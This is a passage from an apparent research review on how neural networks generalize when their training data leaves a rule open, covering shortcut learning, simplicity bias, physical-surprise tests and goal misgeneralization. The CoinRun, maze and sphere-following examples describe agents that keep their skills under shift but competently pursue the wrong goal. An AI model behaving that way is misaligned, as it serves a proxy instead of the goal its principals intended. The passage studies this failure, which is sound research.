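The ordinary test cannot distinguish the two rules, so Li and colleagues looked inside the networks. At the end-of-string marker, where the network gives its answer, some attention heads consistently attended more either to positions where the running total was negative or to positions where it was not. In `())(`, only the third position has a negative total.

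The researchers could identify these heads using only strings of the kind used in training. Networks with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on conflict strings. Among networks with the same depth and weight decay, the presence of these heads still helped predict which rule a network followed, as long as those networks varied in their behaviour.

The heads did not always help the networks follow the nesting rule, however. Li and colleagues replaced all the attention in each network with uniform attention, so that every earlier position counted equally. Networks whose heads always favoured negative totals then followed the rule less, but networks whose heads favoured negative or non-negative totals depending on the sign of the final total followed it more. In the latter networks, the attention pattern was a sign of the nesting rule even though it interfered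 with following it.

The same change lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.5% on average. A part of a network can therefore look unimportant on ordinary data but strongly affect the exceptions.

### Variation between runs on real data

The bracket networks were tiny, and the researchers designed the ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues offer a way to look for similar ambiguity in practical systems. If the training data taught the wrong rule, identically trained models should all fail in the same way. If they instead score equally on ordinary inputs but differ widely on new ones, that suggests the data did not determine which rule they learned.

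Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, were trained with different random seeds. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On brightened photographs, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the training data determined the models' behavior less fully on some kinds of new input than on others.

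An example from genetics is closer to the case of two cues that always agree. People often inherit certain genetic variants together, so a score that predicts a trait can use one variant in place of another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of variants from the same groups. The scores did about equally well on British participants but varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. A score's performance on the British participants poorly predicted its performance on the others, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

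Language models vary in a similar way. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) studied the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often get the right answer by saying yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

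McCoy and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on this task 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Accuracy on ordinary test examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The training set consisted of natural sentences, and McCoy and colleagues did not establish that it contained no counterexamples to the shortcut, so the regularity may have had a few exceptions in training.

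*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up on the same 100 models. The models that used the shortcut and those that used grammar lay in separate basins, regions of low error with higher error between them. This may explain how a small difference at the start can have a lasting effect, because a model that enters one basin during training is unlikely to cross into the other.

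### Why the data cannot set some weights

The input that never varies, such as the black corner pixel in images of handwritten digits, shows most exactly what the data leave open. Training adjusts each weight according to how the error E would change if the weight changed. If wᵢⱼ is the weight on pixel *i* and zⱼ is the weighted total that reaches unit *j* of the first layer, the chain rule gives

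∂E/∂wᵢⱼ = Σₙ (∂E/∂zₙⱼ) xₙᵢ,

where the sum runs over the training images and xₙᵢ is the value of pixel *i* in image *n*. If the pixel is 0 in every image, every term is 0. The data then give no reason to change the weight, however many mistakes the network makes.

In ordinary training, weight decay shrinks the idle weight. With a learning rate η and a penalty of strength λ, each step multiplies the idle weight *w* by (1 − ηλ). If ηλ is 0.001, less than 1% of the starting value remains after 5,000 steps. The penalty is the only reason a lit corner later has almost no effect on the network's output, since a large weight would have fitted the training images just as well.

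Without the penalty, the weight keeps its starting value. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained this way remained fairly robust, because standard methods start the weights at small values. With larger starting weights, most alterations to the images did more damage.

In a Bayesian network, the idle weight keeps its prior distribution, as long as the prior treats it as independent of the other weights. Random weights with an average of zero cancel out in a linear model, where the average prediction is the same as that of a single model with the average weights. They need not cancel in a neural network, which applies a nonlinear function before the averaging. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones alone. Suppose a unit would otherwise receive a total of 0, and the idle weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation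 α. A lit pixel of value *x* then raises the unit's average output to α|x|/√(2π), or about 0.4α|x|. A brighter pixel therefore disturbs the network more, even though it carries no information about the digit.

### Fixed relations between inputs

The same argument applies when inputs vary but always keep a fixed linear relation to each other. Suppose someone stores greyscale photographs as colour images, so the red, green and blue values of each pixel are always equal. If all three have the value *x*, a unit receives (w_r + w_g + w_b)x from that pixel. The training data can constrain the sum of the three weights but not the differences between them.

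Weight decay makes the three weights equal, because that gives the smallest penalty for a given sum. If red rises slightly in a new image and green falls by the same amount, the two changes cancel and the unit receives the same total as before. In a Bayesian network, the difference between the red and green weights keeps its random prior value, so the same tint changes the total. Other tints do affect the ordinary network's unit, which responds to a rise in red alone as if the grey had become a little brighter.

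Izmailov and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by adding noise in particular directions, meaning combinations of pixels. Ordinary and Bayesian networks were about equally robust to noise in the 50 directions in which the training images varied most. Noise in the 50 directions in which the images varied least hardly affected the ordinary network, but the Bayesian one did much worse.

A similar gap appears on photographs. On the most heavily pixelated images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, a Bayesian network scored 44% and an ordinarily trained network scored 69%, although the Bayesian network was more than 5 points better on the unaltered photographs. Pixelation changes an image in several ways, so these scores alone don't show that broken linear relations caused the gap.

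Izmailov and colleagues got better evidence about the cause by changing the prior. Their new prior kept weights small in the directions in which the training images hardly varied. On noisy digits, it raised a Bayesian convolutional network's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%. It helped little with fog and brightness changes, which had reduced one such network to guessing. Those changes raise the image's average pixel value, and to improve the results the researchers needed a different prior, which limited the sum of the weights in each filter.

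The Bayesian network represents what the data leave open more faithfully than the ordinary one, yet it performs worse. The ordinary network does better because its bias towards zero happens to suit noise. If a lit corner in the new images meant that the digit was upside down, the same bias would make the network miss useful information.

### Ignoring a regularity and relying on it

Distribution shift can therefore break a regularity without affecting a model that ignores it, but a model that relies on the regularity will give different or wrong answers. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset in which either outcome is possible. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to give the label.

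To find out which half of each image the networks used, Shah and colleagues shuffled one half among the test images, so that it no longer had any connection to the label. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles hardly changed it. Both tests broke the same regularity, the pairing of 0s with cars and 1s with trucks. The networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, so breaking the regularity caused errors only when the vehicle determined the correct answer.

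To predict whether a model will fail when a regularity breaks, one must therefore also know which part of the input the model uses and which part determines the right answer. For an agent, training may leave open which goal it pursues, and if it pursues the wrong one, the failure is called goal misgeneralization.

### When every run chooses the same rule

One objection to this view is that the outcome is often predictable, and it seems odd to call a case undecided if training reliably produces the same answer. Shah and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the digits and vehicles, and all of them used the digits. Every one-layer bracket network trained with weight decay learned to count. The 100 BERT models disagreed widely about swapped sentences, but none scored above 4% on some passive pairs, such as "the senators were helped by the managers" and "the senators helped the managers".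 Vision-language models from different companies mostly answer "four" when they miscount the legs of a five-legged animal.

The reply is that the data alone leave the case undecided, even when the whole training procedure settles it. The bracket experiment supports this, because Li and colleagues changed the procedure and kept the data the same. One-layer networks mostly counted, while two-layer networks mostly came close to nesting. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, all scored above 60% on the conflict strings, so none had learned to count. If the data alone determined which law a network learned, adding a layer should not have changed it.

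McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the same mixed result. Researchers trained six types of network 100 times each on data that fitted two rules. Some types learned the same rule in every run, while others learned one rule in some runs and the other rule in the rest. Whether the outcome looks settled can therefore depend on the type of network.

Much of the consistency comes from *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules even when more complex ones also fit the data. Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes. In one of their artificial datasets, a single cut along one input separated the classes. Along each of the other inputs, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts. Every input predicted the label perfectly, but the networks used only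 the single-cut input. They still relied on it after the researchers added enough noise to limit its accuracy to 95%, while the banded inputs could still give 100%.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain why more data may not help. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, and an ideal learner chooses the rule *p* that minimizes

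L(p) + N · K(p),

where L(p) is the length of the rule in bits, N is the number of examples and K(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's predictions. If two rules fit equally well, the second term is the same for both, so the learner chooses the shorter rule whether it has a thousand examples or a billion. If the shorter rule fits even slightly worse, its disadvantage grows with N until the longer rule wins. Marty and colleagues report that real networks made the predicted changes of rule on images of coloured digits, although the formula itself describes an ideal learner.

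Using the formula requires knowing which rule is shorter for a given network, and researchers don't agree on how to measure that. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several proposals. A feature might count as simple if it varies slowly across inputs, if it depends on only a few combinations of them, if a probe can read it from an untrained network, or if a short program can compute it. Li and colleagues' results suggest that no single ranking will work for every network, because weight decay favoured counting at some depths and nesting at another.

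The source of the bias is also uncertain. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defined it rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work that found the bias in networks with random weights and traced it to activation functions such as ReLU, which would make it a property of the network's design more than of training. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) calls it "not fully explained". For now, it is easier to explain a network's choice afterwards than to predict what a new design will choose.

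The bias is not absolute, either. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digits and vehicles and found networks that used the vehicle half, which standard training leads networks of this kind to neglect.

The reply concedes to the law view that a finished network may not be undecided. A bracket network that labels all 1,000 conflict strings true, for example, behaves just as if counting were a law. The two views differ more clearly about retraining with another design or random seed. The new network should also learn the law if the data taught it, but may learn a different rule if the data left the case open.

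That test is hard to run on the largest models because training each model hundreds of times would cost far too much. Li and colleagues think that random variation may matter less at larger scales. D'Amour and colleagues have some evidence from a larger image classifier, first trained on 300 million images. They made 30 copies that shared this first stage and differed only in the final training. The standard deviation of accuracy on pixelated photographs was 0.8 percentage points, down from 2.4 for the smaller classifier, but on low-contrast photographs it was 1.9 points, up from 0.8.

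## The view that models hold a strong expectation that evidence can overturn

A large model rarely learns a regularity in isolation. Even if every dog in its training data had four legs, the data would probably include three-legged stools, two-headed calves and myths about eight-legged horses. On this view, the model learns from such cases that things can have unusual numbers of parts, so it gives a five-legged dog a low but nonzero probability. A clear enough picture can then make five legs more probable than four.

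Bayes' rule shows how such an expectation differs from a law:

P(five | picture) / P(four | picture) = [P(picture | five) / P(picture | four)] × [P(five) / P(four)].

Suppose that, before the model receives a picture of a dog, five legs are a millionth as likely as four. If a sharp photograph is ten million times as likely to come from a five-legged dog as from a four-legged one, it makes "five" ten times as likely as "four". If a blurred photograph is only a thousand times as likely, "four" remains a thousand times as likely as "five". If P(five) were exactly zero, no photograph could change it. Neural networks may not compute anything like this, but the calculation makes the view testable, because the answer should depend on the strength of the evidence. The counting results partly fit, since strong hints helped GPT-4.1 much more than mild warnings did.

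Evidence can also fail to affect a model at any of three stages. A model *notices* an exception if its internal activity or output changes when the exception appears. It *accepts* the exception if it then treats the regularity as having failed, for example by answering "five". It *acts* on the exception if its later choices account for the failure, as when an agent finds that heavy balls fall slowly and adjusts its next throw.

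### Impossible and unlikely events

Language models assign probabilities to sentences, so researchers can check whether a model expects some events less than others. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, compared pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". For a model that reads from left to right, the score of a sentence with words w₁ to wₙ is

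log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Both sentences contain the same words, so the frequency of individual words can't explain why a model prefers one of them.

The five models ranged from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023). They scored the sensible sentence higher in 93% to 98% of the 128 pairs where swapping the nouns usually produced an impossible event. They did so in 74% to 84% of the 129 pairs where the swap produced an event that was only unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny. People rated the sensible sentence higher in 100% of the first set and 95% of the second.

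These figures suggest that the models treat some events as more likely than others, but the figures are weak evidence about physical regularities. A laptop that buys a teacher breaks a rule about what kinds of things can buy, and a model can learn that rule from which words appear together. A small network trained on only about a million words preferred the sensible sentence in 80% of those pairs.

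Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, separated impossible events from inconceivable ones. They call chilling a drink with ice probable, with snow improbable, and with fire impossible. Chilling a drink with yesterday is inconceivable, because yesterday could not chill a drink in any world. Their main sentences came from *Shades of Zero* (2025), which has 70 sets of phrases. The phrases in each set share a beginning, such as "baking a cake inside", and have a different ending for each category. *Shades of Zero* estimates that the four kinds of sentence are about equally frequent in ordinary text, so a model would struggle to sort them by frequency.

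Lepori and colleagues fed a model both sentences of a pair, recorded its internal activity at the final full stop of each, and subtracted one sentence's activity from the other's. They averaged these differences over many pairs to get a direction *v* that represents the difference between two categories. To classify a new pair with activities r₁ and r₂, they compared r₁·v with r₂·v and put the sentence with the larger product in the first category.

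In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method distinguished every pair of categories at least as well as sentence probabilities did. It also worked on other kinds of impossibility, such as someone about to be born with two wings. Michaelov and others had earlier used sentence probabilities and concluded that language models cannot reliably tell impossible events from improbable ones. The newer result suggests that larger models do encode the difference, although this distinction appeared last as models grew and as training went on.

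The directions also captured differences of degree. Lepori and colleagues used them to predict what share of people would call an event possible. For staying awake five hours, five days and five years, the predictions from Gemma-2-9B were 94%, 67% and 25%, and the actual shares were 100%, 53% and 5%. Predictions from sentence probability alone were about 60% for all three.

This is good evidence that Gemma-2-9B encodes a scale of possibility. But the percentages are not the model's own probabilities, because the researchers used human answers to convert its internal activity into percentages. The sentences also test what a model expects before an exception appears, not how it would respond to one. Because the models were trained on web text, these regularities may have had counterexamples in training.

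### How researchers measure surprise in a video model

Video comes closer to an unbroken regularity. Cameras do not record balls that cease to exist, although a cut between shots can make an object vanish from one frame to the next. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. Its encoder turns video into lists of numbers that describe the content, and its predictor learns to fill in the description of regions the researchers have hidden. The training videos showed people cooking, playing sports and handling objects, and carried no labels about physics.

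To measure surprise, the researchers give the trained model the first few frames of a clip, and the predictor produces a description ẑₜ of the frames that should follow. The encoder then processes the real continuation and produces its description zₜ. The surprise at time *t* is the distance between the two,

Sₜ = ‖ẑₜ − zₜ‖₁,

which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. The researchers move the starting point forward by two frames, repeat the calculation and average the results over the clip. They do the same for a second clip that matches the first except for one impossible event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both clips but never reappears in one of them. The model passes if the impossible clip has the higher surprise.

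V-JEPA passed on 98% of the pairs in IntPhys and 66% in GRASP, which both use simulated scenes, and on 62% in InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. Guessing would give 50%. V-JEPA's scores are close to best-case figures, because the researchers generally chose, for each physical rule, the number of opening frames that gave the highest score.

The results depended heavily on the rule. In GRASP, a smaller version of V-JEPA passed on 98.1% of pairs testing whether unsupported objects fall, compared with 58.4% for untrained networks. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks when solid objects passed through each other, or when an object stayed still after another hit it. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos for the model to learn them well. If so, a model may show little surprise at an exception because it never formed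 a firm expectation.

The differences in surprise were also small. On IntPhys clips about whether objects keep existing, average surprise was 0.57 for impossible clips and 0.56 for possible ones. The test can detect such a small difference because the two clips in a pair match in every other way. Ordinary events that are hard to predict, such as a new object entering the picture, also raise the score, so a high score on a single clip does not show that the clip breaks a physical law.

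### Why surprise differs from refusal

The surprise score compares the model's prediction with the encoder's description of what actually happened. If the encoder described the vanished ball as still present, its description would match the prediction and the impossible event would not raise the score. A higher score therefore shows that the exception changed V-JEPA's internal description of the scene, which is what this report means by noticing an exception.

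A model can encode an exception and still answer as if it weren't there. LLaVA-OneVision-S, for example, encoded the fifth leg but answered "four".

Surprise at the ball's disappearance also does not show whether the model updates its later predictions. If it starts predicting a scene without the ball, its surprise should fall again, but if it keeps predicting the ball's return, its surprise would stay high. An average over the whole clip does not distinguish these patterns. V-JEPA also produces a single prediction without probabilities for the alternatives, so its error cannot show whether it treated the disappearance as a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-billion event. Without that information, we cannot work out how much evidence should be enough to overturn the expectation.

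Models that can answer in words have not always done better. Garrido and colleagues told two of them, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, that exactly one of two clips broke the laws of physics, and asked which. Both scored only slightly above untrained networks. The two models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but they show that a system can fail to find an exception even when told that one is present.

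### Exceptions learned from related constructions

If a model can learn from related exceptions, it should accept some exceptions that were absent from its training data. Grammar allows a controlled test of this. In English, "a" normally introduces a singular noun, but people also say "a beautiful five days". In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed all 2,448 examples of this construction that they could find from a training text of 100 million words, then trained small language models from scratch on what remained.

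The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable. To pass on a phrase, a model had to score it above four faulty versions. For "a beautiful five days", these would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Models trained on the full text passed 70% of the time, and models trained on text without the construction passed 47% of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. A model that scored all five versions at random would pass 20% of the time. The 47% rate is well above both figures.

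The search for examples may have missed a few, so the researchers checked whether the missed examples could explain the result. They replaced 300 examples with a scrambled word order, to imitate a search that had missed 300, and the models' scores hardly changed. They also trained models on text in which every example had the scrambled order "five beautiful a days". These models passed only 37% of the time on the scrambled order, which was in their training text, and about 43% of the time on the real construction, which was not. The rest of the language evidently supported the real construction more than the scrambled one.

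To find out what that support was, Misra and Mahowald removed other kinds of phrase along with the construction. They then measured how probable the models found acceptable examples of it, using the score

(1/n) log [P(phrase | context) / P₀(phrase)],

where *n* is the length of the phrase and P₀ is the probability that its words would have from their frequencies alone.

| What Misra and Mahowald also removed | Example | Occurrences in the text | Effect on the score |
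|---|---|---|---|
| Other determiners before an adjective, a number and a noun | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| Plurals after "a few", "a dozen" and similar | "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large drop |
| All plural amounts treated as singular, including those after "a few" | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large drop |
| Enough phrases to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" or "an" | "a beautiful" | 571,874 | Large drop |

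Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days" had little effect, even though they look most like the missing construction. The phrases that helped were those that treat a plural amount as a single thing, as "a beautiful five days" does. Removing a large amount of random text had a smaller effect than removing these, so the loss of data does not explain the drops. The last row of the table reflects a simpler pattern. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, which favours "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful". A model that only counted short word sequences was also sensitive to this pattern, but the other removals had little effect on it.

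This experiment supports the view for regularities that have related exceptions in the training data. The data contained no examples of "a" followed by an adjective, a number and a plural noun, but it contained tens of thousands of other exceptions to the broader rule that "a" introduces a singular noun. The result suggests that a model trained without five-legged dogs could still learn about extra legs from calves or insects that have them, and that it would do worse if those were missing too. The grammar results alone don't show that the same holds for pictures.

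The test also compared "a beautiful five days" only with faulty versions of the same phrase, not with the usual wording, "five beautiful days". A model could therefore pass every item and still almost never produce the construction.

### Agents that must discover altered laws

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) requires a language model to revise a rule in response to evidence, which the studies of sentences, video and grammar did not. Its 324 tasks cover 12 areas of physics, and each is based on a hidden, altered version of a known law. The model chooses experiments, receives the results and then submits an equation.

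According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the alterations keep the units on both sides of the equation consistent, and an agent succeeds mainly by submitting an equation mathematically equivalent to the hidden one. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), which ran the benchmark on models from 2026, reports 27 tasks for each area of physics. The tasks combine three levels of difficulty, three versions of the law and three settings: the law alone, in a simple system, or in a complex system.

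The familiar law of gravity makes the force between two masses proportional to 1/r², where *r* is the distance between them. Suppose an agent expects this law, but the hidden law uses 1/r^1.5. If the agent doubles the distance, the familiar law predicts that the force will fall to 25% of its earlier value, but the measured force falls only to about 35%. One careful experiment is enough to rule out the familiar law. Finding the right exponent takes more measurements, and an agent that accepts any rough fit will miss it.

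Zheng and colleagues found that the best models could discover altered laws, but this ability declined sharply as the surrounding system became more complex or when the measurements contained even a little noise. Access to a tool for running code sometimes made the stronger models worse, because they stopped exploring too soon and settled on an inferior equation.

The successes count against the strict law view, since reciting the textbook law never solves an altered task. The failures are harder to interpret, because an agent that stops early might submit either the textbook law or a new equation that fits its first few measurements. Complex systems and noise would also make an unfamiliar law harder to find, even for an agent that didn't expect the familiar one.

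NewtonBench agents also have an advantage over a model in ordinary use, because they are told to find a law and so don't have to notice for themselves that something is wrong.

### Noticing an exception without a prompt

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, removed that advantage. They placed 12 recent language models in a simulated room with balls and boxes, which the models could push, throw, lift and combine with tools of their own design. Fourteen scenes each had one altered law. In one, two balls rose into the air whenever they were close together. A fifteenth followed ordinary physics. The researchers prompted the models to explore freely for up to 100 turns, without mentioning altered laws.

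A discovery counted only if the final report described the altered law correctly and the model's own experiments supported every claim in it. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the reports. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. The published percentages are consistent with 42 runs per model, three in each altered scene, which would mean Astra made seven discoveries.

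The 11 models that scored zero may still have accepted that ordinary physics did not hold. Claude Opus 5 described the altered law correctly in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports met the standard for evidence. Of Astra's reports, 97.6% met that standard, but only 19.0% described the full law. In one scene, Astra established that the red balls it tested attracted each other, but not how the attraction changed with distance or whether it applied to other red balls. That report failed, although Astra had plainly accepted that ordinary physics did not hold. The benchmark measures complete discovery, so its scores understate how often models notice and accept exceptions.

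The records of individual runs show more clearly where the process breaks down. In one scene, a constant force drives a red ball north, and any push or throw pauses the force for ten units of time. Astra was holding the blue ball and planning a collision test when the red ball began to move. It postponed the test, measured the delay and checked whether pushing the blue ball also reset the delay, and so found the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar restart but carried on with its planned tests. It stopped after 10.9 turns on average, which left little room for follow-up experiments.

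Yang and colleagues then gave Astra a research task, a notice that laws might be altered and a clue about the particular scene. Its discovery rate rose from 16.7% (seven runs) to 28.6% (12 runs), and it needed fewer turns. The numbers are small, and the result does not show which kind of help mattered because Astra received all three together. It suggests that part of Astra's difficulty was deciding what to investigate. But Astra still failed in most runs, so working out the exact law was a larger obstacle than noticing that one had changed.

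Raising the limit to 500 turns did not help. Astra still stopped after about 40 and made no more discoveries than before. The ability to build tools helped more. Without it, the discovery rate was 4.8%. A model may therefore keep an expectation because it never collects the evidence that could overturn it. Under distribution shift, such a model could fail when a regularity breaks, even if it would have handled the break correctly had the task directed it to look.

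A model can also give up a familiar law too easily. In the scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36.1% of the reports, either because they claimed that a law had changed or because they explained ordinary events without enough support. One DeepSeek model pushed a ball on two surfaces, saw it travel farther on a grey tile and concluded that the tile had less friction. The tile was only decoration, and the ball was already moving before each push. Different starting speeds could explain the distances under ordinary physics, so the result was almost as likely with normal friction as with reduced friction. By Bayes' rule, it should have barely changed the model's expectation.

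## How many counterexamples change what is learned

Adding a few exceptions to the training data should make little difference to a model that learned a regularity as a law. If a few exceptions do produce a different rule, the original rule was only one of several that training could have produced. The number of exceptions needed to change the rule varies widely, and depends on their kind and how often they occur.

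### A coin that is always in the same place

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end, but generally ran past the coin.

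This is goal misgeneralization because the agents kept their skills under distribution shift but used them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that lost its skills and got stuck at the first obstacle in the new levels would also earn no reward, but that would not be goal misgeneralization.

Langosco and colleagues next trained new agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. When that share was just 2%, the agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares helped further. At 2%, the coin was still at the end in at least 98% of levels, yet the agents no longer learned mainly to go to the end. This counts against the law view. However, these agents met exceptions throughout training, so the result doesn't show how hard it would be to correct an agent that had already learned to run to the end.

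The coin seems to have had some influence even on the agents trained without exceptions. An agent that runs to the end will hit some coins by accident, and Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this would happen if the agent could not see the coin. The agents missed the coin less often than this estimate implied.

Two later experiments cast doubt on the coin's influence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained CoinRun agents with a different algorithm and found that they earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that kept moving and jumping to the right. They think the agent's small advantage came from avoiding hazards. The three groups used different baselines or training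 methods, so it is unclear whether the coin itself influenced the agents.

Counterexamples can help even when they cover only part of the possible range. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth, and these agents then collected coins placed anywhere in the level. The training levels also fit the rule "run to the last fifth, then look for the coin", but the agents did not learn that rule.

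Experiments in mazes gave a different result from those in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. As they made the region larger, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. Exceptions near the corner rule out "go to the corner square", but they are consistent with "go to that part of the maze and look around". It is unclear why agents learned such a rule in the mazes but not in CoinRun.

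A single training run can also produce two different rules. In the CoinRun agents, the network that chose actions learned to move right, while the critic, a second network that estimated future reward, learned to value the end wall. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and a visible coin made no measurable difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave the highest value to staying beside it.

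### Agents that keep going despite bad results

In CoinRun, the agent gets no evidence that it has made a mistake when it runs past the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues describe an agent that did get such evidence. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. During training, it often had a partner that visited them in the correct order, so following the partner always worked.

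The researchers then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the partner anyway and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It lost reward at each wrong sphere and received its past rewards as input, so it had the information it needed to stop following. This is strong evidence of law-like behaviour, because the regularity had no counterexamples in training and the agent kept relying on it despite clear evidence against it.

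Another of their examples shows how more varied training can prevent the problem. In a small grid world, agents earned reward for apples and lost it when monsters caught them. They could also pick up shields, which gave no reward but protected them from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. When they played for 200 steps, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

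A regularity in a prompt can have a similar effect. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten examples in which it asked a user for the values of exactly two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" The examples had shown that the number of questions could change within a conversation as values became known, but every conversation had included at least one question. Gopher dates from 2021, so current models may well avoid this mistake.

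### The share of conflict levels that agents need

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that the share of exceptions needed depends on the task. They tested shares much smaller than the 2% that was enough in CoinRun, and built three environments in which a mouse moves through randomly generated mazes. In each, most training levels rewarded the right goal and a wrong goal equally, or nearly so. The rest were conflict levels, in which the two goals called for different behaviour.

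| Environment | Ordinary levels | Conflict levels | Share of conflict levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | The cheese is in the top left corner | The cheese is elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | The cheese and a dish are in the same place | The cheese and the dish are apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful | 10 keys and 3 chests, so most keys are useless | About 10% |

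The mouse earned reward for reaching the cheese or, in the third environment, for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The researchers varied the share of conflict levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They also trained some agents without any conflict levels and others only on conflict levels. They tested every agent on conflict levels only.

When conflict levels made up a smaller share of levels than the table lists, ordinary training led to goal misgeneralization. The agents did well on ordinary levels, but on conflict levels they competently pursued the wrong goal, such as reaching the empty corner. An agent in Cheese in the Corner could encounter a conflict level once in every hundred levels and still learn to go to the corner. Because the program kept generating new levels, even a small share could add up to many counterexamples over a training run.

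Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not fully explain why the threshold is lower in Cheese on a Dish. One possibility is that a fixed corner is easier to learn than an object that moves from maze to maze, while cheese and a dish are about equally easy to find. Conflict levels would then have to overcome a stronger inductive bias in the corner maze. Much longer training in Cheese on a Dish made the agents slightly more robust, so the threshold depends partly on when training stops.

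### Why training can overlook rare counterexamples

Ordinary training aims for the highest average return, where the return is the total reward in a level, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that 0.1% of training levels are conflict levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each conflict level. Compared with the best possible behaviour, its average loss is at most

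0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001.

If training only gets within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can't reliably distinguish this mouse from one that looks for the cheese. The difference becomes large when conflict levels are common. If they make up 90% of the levels after training, and the mouse loses more than 0.5 on each by going to the corner, its average loss is more than 0.45.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this in their first theorem. Let α be the share of conflict levels in training and ε the largest average loss that training might leave uncorrected. If α is no greater than ε, training could result in behaviour that fully pursues the wrong goal in later use.

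The theorem shows that such an outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. A mouse that looks for the cheese is also good enough, so inductive bias and chance determine which kind of mouse training produces. Rare counterexamples can therefore leave behavior in the exceptional case almost as undecided as having none. The theorem also does not predict the thresholds in the table, because ε is unknown for a real training run.

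Marty and colleagues' compression formula describes an ideal learner that finds the best trade-off between a rule's length and its accuracy for each amount of data. With enough data, any fixed share of exceptions makes the longer, more accurate rule worthwhile for this learner. The same may not hold for real training, which stops early and finds only an approximate solution.

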